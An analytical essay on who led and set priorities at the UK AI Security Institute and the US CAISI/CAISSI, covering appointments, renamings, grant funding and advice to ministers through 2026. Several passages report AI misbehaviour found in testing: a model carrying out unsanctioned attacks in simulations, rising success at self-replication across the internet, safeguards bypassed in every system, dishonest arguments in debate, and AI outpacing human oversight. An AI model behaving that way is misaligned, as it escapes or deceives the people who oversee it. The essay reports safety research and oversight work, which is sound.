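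After Fall resigned in July, a department official said that everyone had understood from the beginning that his appointment was interim. The department had not described it that way in April, and officials have an obvious reason to play down the loss of a director after three months. But Bennet also reported that Arvind Raman, the Director of NIST, had already spent some weeks assessing candidates for the permanent job, which fits the official's version.

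Raman then took the job himself. A Commerce spokesperson told CyberScoop that he would "continue to oversee CAISI" while serving as its acting director, which means he supervises himself. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* page lists him under both of Locascio's old titles, with Burkhardt as his deputy. He is an engineer, so the institute has a head with technical training, but he also has to run the rest of NIST.

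By October 2026 the administration had renamed the institute again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST still refers to the center as its own in its list of news. On 8 November the Associated Press reported, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the center still had no permanent leader and Raman was filling in.

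### Managers in the White House

The chain of command may have changed in practice, even though the center is still part of NIST. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the news site The Information reported on 12 October a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men to "co-manage" the center six months earlier.

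Burns left and Fall arrived in April, six months before October. If the official was right, Fall may have had two managers in the White House for most or all of his time as director, as well as the Director of NIST and the Commerce Secretary. A White House official, speaking to The Information, blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Each official's account suited his or her own side, with the first presenting the arrangement as Lutnick's generous idea and the second as a remedy for Commerce's failings.

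The Associated Press has since supported part of this. Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told it that people at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News reported no confirmation from the White House, which did not answer specific questions about the center. Neither report identifies the three officials or shows that they have moved.

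White House personnel have also been changing. In October, Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his coordinator for AI. On 23 November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton would also run the cyber office temporarily while Kirsten Davies awaits Senate confirmation as National Cyber Director. If the co-management role belongs to that office rather than to Cairncross personally, Clayton is now one of the institute's two reported managers.

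### Is there still a technical chief?

NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that CAISI assessed Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro in the first half of 2026. Under its newest name, the center has also published advice on handling incidents during the training and testing of AI. Somebody must be leading this technical work, but no official announcement since June 2025 seems to name a chief technology officer or a head of AI safety, and the statements about Fall and Raman concern only the director.

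NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) still describes Christiano as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. NIST last updated the page in April 2024, and the institute has changed its name twice since then, so the page doesn't show where he is now. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* would be a natural place to introduce a technical chief, but it opens with the center's role as industry's main contact in government. The post may have lapsed, or a scientist may be doing the job under a less prominent title. One of the three unnamed officials could well be that person.

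### Compared with the British co-leadership

The American institute has had at most one clear head at a time, while the British plan of June 2026 was for two. An American director could settle a dispute between the scientists and everybody else, but the British co-leaders could not always have settled one between themselves. The disadvantage of a single head became obvious in 2026, when a dismissal and a resignation each left the institute without a director. In Britain, a departing Director would have left behind a Chief Research Officer who already shared responsibility for staff and strategy. The closest American equivalent to co-leadership is the reported role of Kratsios and Cairncross, but both were political appointees managing the institute from above, and neither was one of its scientists.

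American directors have also been closer to politics. Kelly came straight from the White House staff, Fall had served in Trump's first administration, and Raman is acting director because he holds a post that the President fills with the Senate's approval. The first two British directors were career officials, and AISI advertised for the next one. That job went to de Zoete, a former political adviser, which narrows the difference between the two countries. However, Labour appointed him despite his work for a Conservative Prime Minister, while the White House dropped Burns within a week of learning that he had worked for a company it objected to.

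The two structures fared very differently when a new party took power. After Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, Oliver Ilott stayed as Director for another year, while Ian Hogarth remained chair and Geoffrey Irving remained one of the research leaders. In the United States, Kelly left about a month after Trump took office. Of the seven posts that Raimondo filled, only the directorship is known to have survived, and it has been vacant or temporarily filled for much of the time since then.

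The British co-leadership has done less well than the British institute. Although it faced only a change of Prime Minister within the same party, the second of its two posts was apparently still empty in late November. Burnham's government may have dropped the idea of equal leaders, but it is just as possible that AISI has not yet found a good enough scientist willing to take the job.

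## Who set research priorities: the evidence of decisions

AISI's Chief Research Officer would have decided which technical areas the institute focused on, but nobody seems to have held that post. Evidence of who sets priorities in practice therefore has to come from decisions other people have made.

These decisions come in three sizes. The largest set the institute's remit, meaning the kinds of harm it studies. Someone must then divide money and staff among those harms, so that cyber attacks might get thirty researchers and fraud five. The smallest decisions concern the design of each study, such as which models to test and what to ask them to do.

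For the most part, ministers set AISI's remit and technical chiefs chose the design of its studies. Technical chiefs did not control money and staff alone, however. A minister announced at least one new team himself, and officials who were not AI scientists managed the researchers and helped choose their direction. In the United States, political leaders gave more detailed instructions than British ministers did.

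To find out who set research priorities, it is more useful to ask who proposed a decision, who announced it and what researchers did differently afterwards than to ask who held formal authority. Until July 2026 the AI Security Institute was a directorate of the ministry, DSIT, and had no separate legal existence. Its officials therefore acted on the Secretary of State's authority in everything they did, including the wording of test questions.

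### The renaming of February 2025

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said he was renaming the institute, which he had the authority to do as Secretary of State. He said the new name matched what most people would expect such a body to do. Its scientists, he said, studied whether AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyber attacks, and whether it could undermine human control. He added that they did not look into freedom of speech or decide what counted as discrimination, and that they were not politicians and should not be.

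The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology wrote in its press release that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In the same release, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". Both statements can be true if researchers had been doing little on either subject. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a dated list of its posts, provides weak evidence that this was the case. Most of the research titles from the year before the renaming concern ways of testing models or of arguing that they are safe, and none mentions bias or free speech. But titles are a rough guide, and AISI's work on societal impacts could have covered bias without a post about it.

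Hogarth, the chair, also stressed continuity, saying that the institute had focused on security from the start. He and Kyle had a reason to say this whether or not it was true, since some of the researchers had presumably joined because they cared about AI safety.

The clearest change in the work was a new criminal misuse team, set up to do research with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. *Our Research Agenda*, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) published less than three months later, describes one of the institute's methods. Researchers and other parts of government wrote a set of requests for help with crimes, including one for advice on embezzling from an employer without the auditors noticing. The researchers reworded the requests to make a larger set and put them to various models. Another language model then graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial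 help or a refusal. AISI admitted that these tests used only text and single requests, and that they measured how willing a model was to help, not how useful its help would be to a criminal.

A minister therefore announced both the institute's purpose and a team that some of its staff would work in. The team may not have been Kyle's own idea, since ministers often announce their officials' ideas. It is also unclear how many people joined it or whether they came from other teams.

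The renaming did not reduce work on the risk that people might lose control of AI, perhaps the concern most associated with the word "safety". On 11 March 2025, less than a month after Kyle's speech, the AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* announced more research on preventing misuse and loss of control. AISI was hiring for its control and alignment teams, and had recently set up a fund to give academics and nonprofits up to £200,000 each.

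The government's case for the new name was partly about economic growth. Kyle argued that businesses would use AI only if they trusted it, so research on its most serious risks would help Britain benefit from the technology sooner. He also stressed that the testing was not a barrier to selling AI products.

Khlaaf (2025), the chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, was worried about AISI's new partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. She took this as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier AI. Her statement does not mention bias. She argued that these models have security weaknesses of their own, and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data from a model trained on it. She welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate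 this, but feared that superficial tests would lead to systems being approved before they were ready. She wanted the evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry.

Kyle had no real answer to this, because he presented AISI's closeness to the companies as a strength. On the day of his speech, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, though a different unit had negotiated it. AISI has since accepted backing from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft for a grant programme. But it has also published results unfavourable to its partners. In September 2026, for example, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. That is some evidence against Khlaaf's fear of easy approval, but it provides little information about military systems. AISI also kept its work on science with both civilian and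 military uses out of the published agenda, so outsiders can't easily judge how rigorous that work is.

### What the research agenda left open

AISI published the agenda on 6 May 2025 without naming an author. techUK (2025), a trade association for British technology companies, said DSIT had released it. Readers therefore can't tell from the document which of Irving, Leung, Ilott and Burnikell contributed most, or how much of it Kyle changed.

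The agenda covers six fields of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science (mainly chemistry and biology), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. AISI chose them by asking whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI made it much worse, and whether a government research body was the best organisation to work on the solution. A scientist and a minister could both accept these criteria, which leave a lot of room for judgement.

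Some of AISI's work counts as "security" only in a broad sense. Its research on societal resilience, new in 2025, includes AI's effects on the labour market and people's excessive reliance on AI. Its research on human influence includes the one-sided emotional attachments people form with chatbots. Either the renaming left AISI considerable freedom or ministers wanted this work too. Both could be true, since ministers have reason to care about jobs.

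AISI wrote in almost every part of the agenda that future topics would be "informed by government priorities" as well as by consultation with experts. It did not explain how a government priority becomes a research topic. More importantly, it gave no budget or number of researchers for any of the six fields, so readers cannot tell from the agenda how large Kyle's criminal misuse team was.

### Irving and the safety cases

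The best account of a technical chief choosing his own work is what Irving wrote in October 2024 about his decision to join AISI. When he was considering the job, most of the institute's technical work was testing models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. He asked what he would do if other people already had that covered. Somebody asked him in reply what he thought, so he wrote a long list of topics on a whiteboard.

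By the time Irving wrote about this, he was spending most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. For example, the argument might be that a coding assistant inside an AI company could not leak secrets because the monitoring would catch it. Researchers can then see which claims still need evidence. Irving was most interested in safety cases about loss of control, including for systems more capable than any that existed.

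AISI's list of posts fits his account. It announced its plans for safety cases in August 2024, four months after he started, and in November published a template for arguing that a system lacks dangerous cyber abilities. More papers on the subject followed in February 2025, four days before the renaming. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that the institute started a Safety Case Team shortly after he arrived and later split it into several teams. The topic was probably on his whiteboard, and if so, a scientist's suggestion became a new part of the organisation within a year or two.

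In both accounts, Irving encourages other researchers to join, so he had a reason to emphasise his freedom. He also didn't say who approved the new team. But the change he described in his own work does not sound much like recruitment material. At first he spent about 80% of his advising time on safety cases and 20% on everything else, from statistics to forecasts of AI progress. By the end he spent about 20% on alignment and 80% across most of the institute's research teams. His influence grew mainly through advice to teams that other people led.

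He thought friction with the rest of government had fallen over the same period, and that people who turned unusual freedom into results tended to get more of it. If he was right, the freedom of AISI's scientists to choose their research depended partly on how useful ministers and officials had found their earlier choices.

Irving's influence is most obvious in the details of the alignment research. *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, published a day after the AI Security Institute's main agenda, focuses first on making AI systems honest. One proposed method is debate, in which developers train AI systems to argue under rules that should make honest answers win. Irving was the lead author of the 2018 paper that AISI cites for this idea. The team also discussed a serious flaw in debate. A dishonest system can sometimes make an argument so tangled that an honest opponent would need an impractical amount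 of time to refute it. A minister, or a deputy director without a technical background, is unlikely to have chosen this as the problem to solve.

### Who manages the researchers

Irving's job title suggests that he ran AISI's research, but *Nate Burnikell*, an official biography, credits Burnikell, a civil servant, with setting its strategy and leading its teams. Official biographies tend to give their subjects plenty of credit, and "set" might mean that Burnikell approved a plan that scientists had written. However, the early 2026 advertisement for a deputy director supports the biography's account.

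Job advertisements from 2025 and 2026 show roughly how these people's roles relate. The table combines several advertisements, so it may not exactly match the structure on any one day.

| Post | Part in choosing research | Place in the structure |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy director | Sets direction for the Research Unit and takes direct responsibility for about half its teams | Works with research directors and team leads |
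| Research director | Directs a technical team or proposes a new one; helps to shape strategy for the whole institute | Worked with Irving and Leung in 2025 |
| Workstream lead | Shapes and carries out the research strategy for one field | Reports to a deputy director |
| Research manager | Manages and recruits a group of specialists | Gets coaching from the workstream lead and research directors |

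The reporting line for workstream leads matters most here. The AI Security Institute advertised for a workstream lead who would provide technical leadership, set research direction for a field, build its team and report to the Research Unit's deputy director. The deputy director might not be a technical specialist, and a research director could be much better at judging the science without being the lead's manager.

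A senior scientist could also have influence without managing anyone directly. In another advertisement, the AI Security Institute named Eric Winsor and Xander Davies as the leaders of a technical team and described them as "advised by" Irving and Gal. Suppose Winsor and Davies wanted to spend three months on a new way to get past a model's safeguards. Irving and Gal could tell them whether the idea was any good, and would probably improve it. If the work needed five more engineers, the deputy director would be the more important person to convince.

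The advisers may still have had influence, since few managers without a technical background would want to overrule two well-known scientists on a scientific question. AISI also wrote in 2025 that a research director would "direct" one of three teams, which is a stronger role than advising. The arrangement probably varied with the people involved.

Not all the deputy directors are career officials like Burnikell. AIDAQ's speaker biography *Konstantin Sietzy* describes a deputy director who leads "Research Unit 1", which tests frontier models and works on ways to reduce their effects on society. Sietzy spent nearly ten years at McKinsey, working on health security and pandemics, and previously ran AISI's recruitment and operations. He does not seem to have been an AI researcher. The number in his unit's name suggests that AISI has divided its research between at least two such managers.

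### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, a fund for outside research, shows how an idea could move from scientists to ministers. In their May 2025 agenda, members of the Alignment Team wrote that they wanted to break alignment into well-defined problems, then find relevant experts not yet working on alignment, such as theoretical computer scientists, and pay them to work on those problems.

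On 30 July the government announced a fund of over £15 million to do much the same thing. *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* quotes both Kyle and Irving. Kyle talked about growth and public services as well as safety, while Irving called alignment one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time. The money and other support came from a coalition that included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud computing business and several philanthropic funders.

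Most likely, the technical side proposed the fund and ministers accepted it. The Alignment Team had described the approach nearly three months before Kyle announced it, and Irving had been working on the subject for years. Ministers still had to agree to spend public money on the fund, and Kyle could have stopped it. Career officials presumably had to make the financial case and arrange the partnerships, though they get no credit for this in the announcements.

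The scientists and outside experts then had a large part in choosing the projects. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute assessed each for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board examined the full proposals. This left 60 projects.

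Some winners were working on ideas other than Irving's. Two economists, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, got money to study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test a way of making the results of AI training more predictable. LawZero, the nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, also won a grant, although Bengio sits on the project's advisory board. AISI did not describe how it handled this connection, or how much say the advisory board had in the awards.

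Funders had less control than their contributions might suggest, at least by their own account. OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million, told reporters that its money did not influence how the project selected grants, as Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* noted. By joining in February 2026, after the first round of applications, OpenAI also had little opportunity to shape that round. (It could still influence later ones simply by giving or withholding money.)

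Politicians announced the results. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* quotes David Lammy, then the Deputy Prime Minister, and Narayan, the AI minister, but no one from the institute. Total funding had reached over £27 million, equal to about two fifths of AISI's annual budget. Outside funders supplied part of that, so the total does not measure how much of its own money AISI chose to spend on alignment.

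The government also promised a second round for the summer, but it did not happen as planned. By August, the AI Security Institute's page *The Alignment Project* had a notice that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. The same page counts more than 60 projects and puts the first round's awards at £27 million. In February, AISI had described that sum as the total available, so it may have run out of money. By the time of the notice, Irving, the programme's most prominent advocate, was also leaving or had left, and the Prime Minister had abolished DSIT. Any of these could explain the change of plan, but AISI did not give a reason.

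### American instructions

Presidents and cabinet secretaries have given the American institute more specific tasks. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, instructed the Department of Commerce to have NIST produce guidance on managing the risks of generative AI and guidelines for developers on red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its faults). NIST also had to start work on ways of evaluating dangerous capabilities in areas such as cyber security and biosecurity.

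The President went well beyond setting a remit. He had chosen particular documents and set their deadlines before the institute had a director or any technical chief. Tabassi and other NIST scientists could still decide what good guidance contained.

The order also makes it harder to separate the politicians who set tasks from the directors who carry them out, because Kelly had helped to write some of the instructions she carried out as director. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than three weeks before she left.

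The institute's August 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were less prescriptive. The institute announced them itself, with Kelly as its spokesperson. Each company agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, and to work with it on ways to evaluate and reduce risks. The agreements didn't specify which dangers to test for, so they probably left that choice to Christiano and his colleagues.

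The American and British institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. The companies had considerable influence over this work because they decided when to release a model and how long before release the testers could see it. A technical chief with two weeks to examine o1, for example, would have to choose tests that could be finished in that time.

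In a statement of June 2025, Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI and listed its duties. CAISI would be industry's main contact in government for testing, and would develop voluntary standards. It would evaluate demonstrable risks, such as those involving cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons. Lutnick also wanted it to compare American AI with that of foreign adversaries, look for hidden weaknesses in the adversaries' systems and oppose burdensome regulation of American companies abroad.

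Kyle and Lutnick both replaced the word "safety" in their institutes' names and kept weapons and cyber attacks in the remit. Kyle told scientists to stay out of political arguments about speech. Lutnick involved his institute in a political argument about foreign regulation, and he also made international competition a research subject, which Kyle had not done.

CAISI's published work seems to have followed these instructions. In July 2026 it and AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and concluded that it was behind the leading American closed models in cyber capability. Both of their joint reports in 2024 were about unreleased American models. CAISI still tests unreleased American models, so Lutnick mostly added to its work rather than replacing it. Nobody has publicly held the title of technical chief at CAISI since the change, so it is impossible to say who chose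 Kimi K3 or designed the tests.

### Choices that fit the hypothesis badly

British ministers have sometimes made choices inside the remit too. In his Munich speech, Kyle said he had instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers had released them openly. He was probably thinking of DeepSeek, the Chinese company he had mentioned earlier in the speech. One might expect a chief scientist, rather than a minister, to decide which models to test.

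AISI has since done much of this work. In the summer of 2026 it reported that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. But any sensible technical chief would have wanted to know this by then, so Kyle's instruction may have made little difference. Kyle had also said that the government could not discuss the results publicly, but AISI evidently decided later that it could discuss some of them.

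Other parts of government have influenced individual studies. In February 2026, AISI published a pilot study, done alongside the government's new Future of Work Unit, of how much AI raises productivity in common office tasks. The study has no obvious connection with security. Perhaps the unit asked for help and AISI had the right skills, or perhaps AISI's societal resilience researchers wanted to do it. Officials outside the institute also helped write the questions for the criminal misuse tests, so the scientists did not choose the design of those tests entirely by themselves.

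Influence has also gone the other way, from scientists to policymakers. Within days of starting in April 2024, Irving was advising on the wording of the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in South Korea that May. He wanted the technical details to be right. Ministers and diplomats still had to agree on the text with the companies, but Irving was helping them decide what the government should ask for.

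The hypothesis is hard to test because ministers and scientists seem to have wanted most of the same things. Kyle renamed the institute and then supported a large alignment fund, so neither side had to give way. A better test would be a decision that a minister imposed on a reluctant technical chief. The exclusion of bias might have been one, and Summerfield, who had led the work on societal impacts since 2024, was the research director it was most likely to affect. Whether or not he objected, he was still a research director in November 2026, and AISI had by then added societal resilience to its agenda.

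## Who advised ministers: the evidence of appointments and letters

From August 2025 to September 2026, Jade Leung was both the UK institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser, so she could tell him what the researchers had found without first going through a Director or a Director General. Before and after that, advice seems to have gone mainly through the Director and the chair, neither of whom had made a career in AI research.

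Civil servants' advice to ministers is normally confidential, so most of the evidence comes from appointments. An appointment shows who had the chance to advise, but not what they said or whether anybody listened. The government rarely publishes the advice itself, but it did publish the letter that AISI's directors sent to Andy Burnham in November 2026.

### The Director and the chair

Formally, the Director reported to the technology secretary through a Director General and the permanent secretary. The Director could also brief the minister in person, and probably did so often, since informing ministers was a large part of the institute's purpose. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued in the institute's founding paper that governments could make effective policy on AI only if they understood it better than they did in 2023.

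Ministers then usually made the public statements themselves. In February 2025 Kyle, rather than Ilott or a scientist, wrote to Parliament about the institute and promised to keep both Houses informed of its work. He also drew on scientific advice from outside the institute, citing an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio for the view that some risks might come from AI models themselves, as well as from people misusing them.

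City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced in April 2026 that AISI's researchers had found Anthropic's Mythos to be the most capable model they had tested for cyber attacks, and the first to complete their simulated network. That month, two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats*, that AI could increasingly find weaknesses that only rare experts could find before.

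In 2023 the chair, Ian Hogarth, reported to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, outside the ordinary management line, though it is unclear whether he still does. He also has more freedom to disagree in public. When Burnham moved to abolish DSIT in July 2026, Hogarth warned, according to Raconteur, that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, but Burnham went ahead. A Director who was a civil servant could hardly have publicly criticised a new Prime Minister's first decision.

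### Ilott's promotion

Oliver Ilott, the institute's founding director, was promoted to interim Director General in August 2025, which made him senior to the institute's next director. His new post covered "AI opportunities" as well as the institute, according to his official biography, *Ollie Ilott*.

When Adam Beaumont took over as interim director in September, he had Ilott as his superior, which probably helped the institute. Ilott knew the staff and the work, and could explain an awkward test result to a minister without much preparation. But he had also been the institute's only previous director, and may have found it hard to leave the job to somebody else, especially an interim director.

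The wider brief matters more for the advice ministers received. Suppose AISI found a serious weakness in a company's model in the same week that other officials were persuading the company to build a data centre in Britain. Before August 2025, Ilott would have argued the institute's side. Afterwards, he was responsible for both sides and could have settled the disagreement before the minister heard about it. That may be good management, because ministers don't want to settle every dispute between their officials, but it also gave one career official a lot of influence over how strongly ministers were warned. Nothing published shows that Ilott ever weakened a warning.

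### Leung's two jobs

Leung's appointment on 15 August 2025 created a way around this line. She replaced Matt Clifford, who had left at the end of July for personal reasons (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). The government's notice, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*, gave her a direct reporting line to the Prime Minister, then Keir Starmer, and to the technology secretary.

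That line applied to the adviser's job. As chief technology officer, she presumably still reported to the institute's Director, who reported to Ilott. Leung could therefore have been both Beaumont's subordinate and the adviser to his minister. If they disagreed about what a test result meant, she could reach Downing Street much more easily than he could.

In Leung, the technical side had somebody close to the Prime Minister who knew how researchers had done the tests. That knowledge can make a difference to the advice a Prime Minister gets. In December 2025, Leung presented AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* to journalists. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes one of its results, that AI models' success rate on tests of copying themselves across the internet had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. But the researchers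 thought models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory, partly because they had trouble getting new computers and keeping access to them. A hurried official might tell a Prime Minister only about the rise in the success rate. Leung was in a good position to explain both findings, though whether she did is not public.

The institute gave up some of her time in return for this access. The government did not say in its notice how much of it would go to each job. When she left, the Cabinet Office called both jobs "full-time", though they can't both have been literally full-time. Her work as adviser also went far beyond testing, to projects that AISI would have had little reason to assign to its chief technology officer. Narayan credited her with securing an AI agreement with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for data centres.

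Losing part of Leung's week was harder on AISI because Ilott was leaving the director's job and Beaumont had not yet arrived. Geoffrey Irving was still chief scientist, with research directors below him, so the research had leaders. But Leung had been one of the few people at AISI with authority across the whole technical side.

The two jobs also had conflicting aims. The adviser was supposed to help Britain gain from AI, while the institute had to be willing to embarrass the companies selling it. Leung could have been tempted to soften a finding that threatened an investment Downing Street wanted. The *Trends Report* is some evidence that this didn't happen, since AISI wrote that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested. The report also praised companies for improving those safeguards, and Leung called the improvement "a really positive story", but this praise could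 be fair too.

Burnham changed the adviser's job soon after he took office. He cut the post of technology secretary, as ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* notes, which removed one of the two posts Leung reported to. He also created an AI Taskforce to lead the government's AI strategy, supported by the Prime Minister's adviser. Leung served him for about ten weeks before giving up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026. The official reason was personal, and nothing published suggests a quarrel.

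She remains in contact with the centre of government as vice-chair of AISI and Security Advisor to the AI Taskforce, and also holds a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She gave up the combined role of running technical work and briefing the Prime Minister on it. As vice-chair she can offer strategic advice, but the Cabinet Office announced no team for her and no direct reporting line to Burnham. Christopher Summerfield and Pawan Mudigonda, the research directors still in post, have no published reporting line to him either.

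AISI still had some connection to Downing Street, because Henry de Zoete had become Director in August. He had himself been an AI adviser to a Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and knew how Downing Street worked. Leung's departure therefore made the Director the institute's best-connected leader, after a year in which that had been a technical chief.

### The institute's department in 2026

AISI now answers to the Cabinet Office. The department's fact sheet of 22 July 2026 lists the institute among the responsibilities moving there, together with AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. The fact sheet is the most authoritative source available because it is the government's own account of the reorganisation.

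The AI Security Institute (AISI) still describes itself online as part of DSIT, even on its web page for the November letter, although this is out of date. The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* can also mislead. It describes a merger of DSIT with the business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST), so someone reading only this article might reasonably assume that AISI had moved to DBIST too.

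Narayan's job adds to the confusion, since he is a minister in both departments. On 7 September, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, wrote to de Zoete to complain that AISI had taken almost two months to respond properly to MPs' request for a meeting, and had then offered a date when Parliament was in recess (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He sent a copy to Narayan at both departments. Byrne evidently considered the Director responsible for the institute's dealings with Parliament, although MPs had made the request in July, before de Zoete started.

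The Cabinet Office has since acted as the responsible department. Its spokesperson has answered press questions about AISI, and it announced Leung's new post. The move brought the institute closer to the Prime Minister, but AISI lost a Secretary of State whose whole job was science and technology. It is not clear which senior official now stands between de Zoete and ministers. Ilott's post as Director General was in DSIT, and the fact sheet did not say who would take over his responsibility for the institute.

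The fact sheet also placed the AI Taskforce inside a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, but assigned AISI only to the Cabinet Office more generally. The taskforce may therefore be closer to Burnham than AISI is. If so, Leung's advisory post with the taskforce could be more useful to AISI than her vice-chairmanship.

### A withheld model and Prime Minister's Questions

The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before releasing it to selected partners on 1 September, although comparable American organisations had received access. The issue reached the House of Commons through the newspaper's report, seven weeks after the move. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that Anthropic had not publicly explained its decision and that TNW could not confirm the story independently.

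Accounts of the report differ on how unusual this was. TNW calls it the first time any major model had been withheld from the institute before launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes it only as the first time AISI had missed pre-release tests of Anthropic's models. ITPro's claim is easier to believe, because the institute has no power to demand models and companies don't announce every model they withhold.

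The story came from unnamed people. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, mentions concern in both the institute and Whitehall, the central government departments. British officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist, in line with the Trump administration. According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), some people in Britain worried that only Washington would review the most advanced models.

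Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September. In the reply quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security, said it could also help to reduce them, and pointed out that he had given Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table. He invited other parties to join the discussion but did not address whether Britain's testers could get the model.

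A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI continued to work with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. The reply was fair about OpenAI but did not deny the report about Anthropic. AISI's Director and technical chiefs do not appear in the published exchange, though they would have known best what access they had asked for.

The newspaper's unnamed sources could have been frustrated officials trying to get the Prime Minister's attention, but they could equally have worked for a company or wanted to put pressure on Anthropic. Burnham may also have known about the problem for days. In questions that UK Parliament published that month, MPs were already asking the government whether developers' own safety tests were good enough. But a public question obliged Burnham to talk about the institute's access to models, which a private memo would not have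 done.

### The letter of November 2026

Manthorpe writes in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham did not regard AI as a priority before he took office. By the end of November, Burnham was reading the institute's advice aloud in Parliament.

The four-page letter from de Zoete and Burnikell is dated Sunday 29 November, and Downing Street published it the next day. That Monday, Burnham quoted its main judgements to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the MPs who chair the other select committees. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reproduces the passages he read.

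De Zoete and Burnikell start from the fact that AI companies now use AI to build their next models. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable one without human involvement, and that system then builds another. Inc. Russia's summary of the letter lists evidence from the companies themselves. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of research work, under human supervision, in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, a typical researcher was overseeing AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

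The danger exists even if people stay involved. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than researchers can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work. An error those systems miss could then affect the next generation of models. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a report by Politico, de Zoete and Burnikell also warned that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun.

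They also judged that present safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, and that there is no reliable evidence the techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They concluded that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but were "highly uncertain" about this. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Much of the evidence also consisted of estimates by the companies, which have commercial reasons to make them impressive.

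#### What the signatures show

The two signatures show that de Zoete and Burnikell were willing to take responsibility for these judgements, but not who wrote them. Senior officials often sign letters their staff drafted, and a letter about the automation of AI research almost certainly involved people who study it. Summerfield, Mudigonda or members of their teams may have written much of the text, or at least checked it.

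Burnikell could also have written much of the letter himself. He had led AISI's technical teams and set its research strategy, so he knew the subject far better than most civil servants. De Zoete is less likely to have written the technical passages, but he may have had more influence on the letter's tone and its requests to the Prime Minister.

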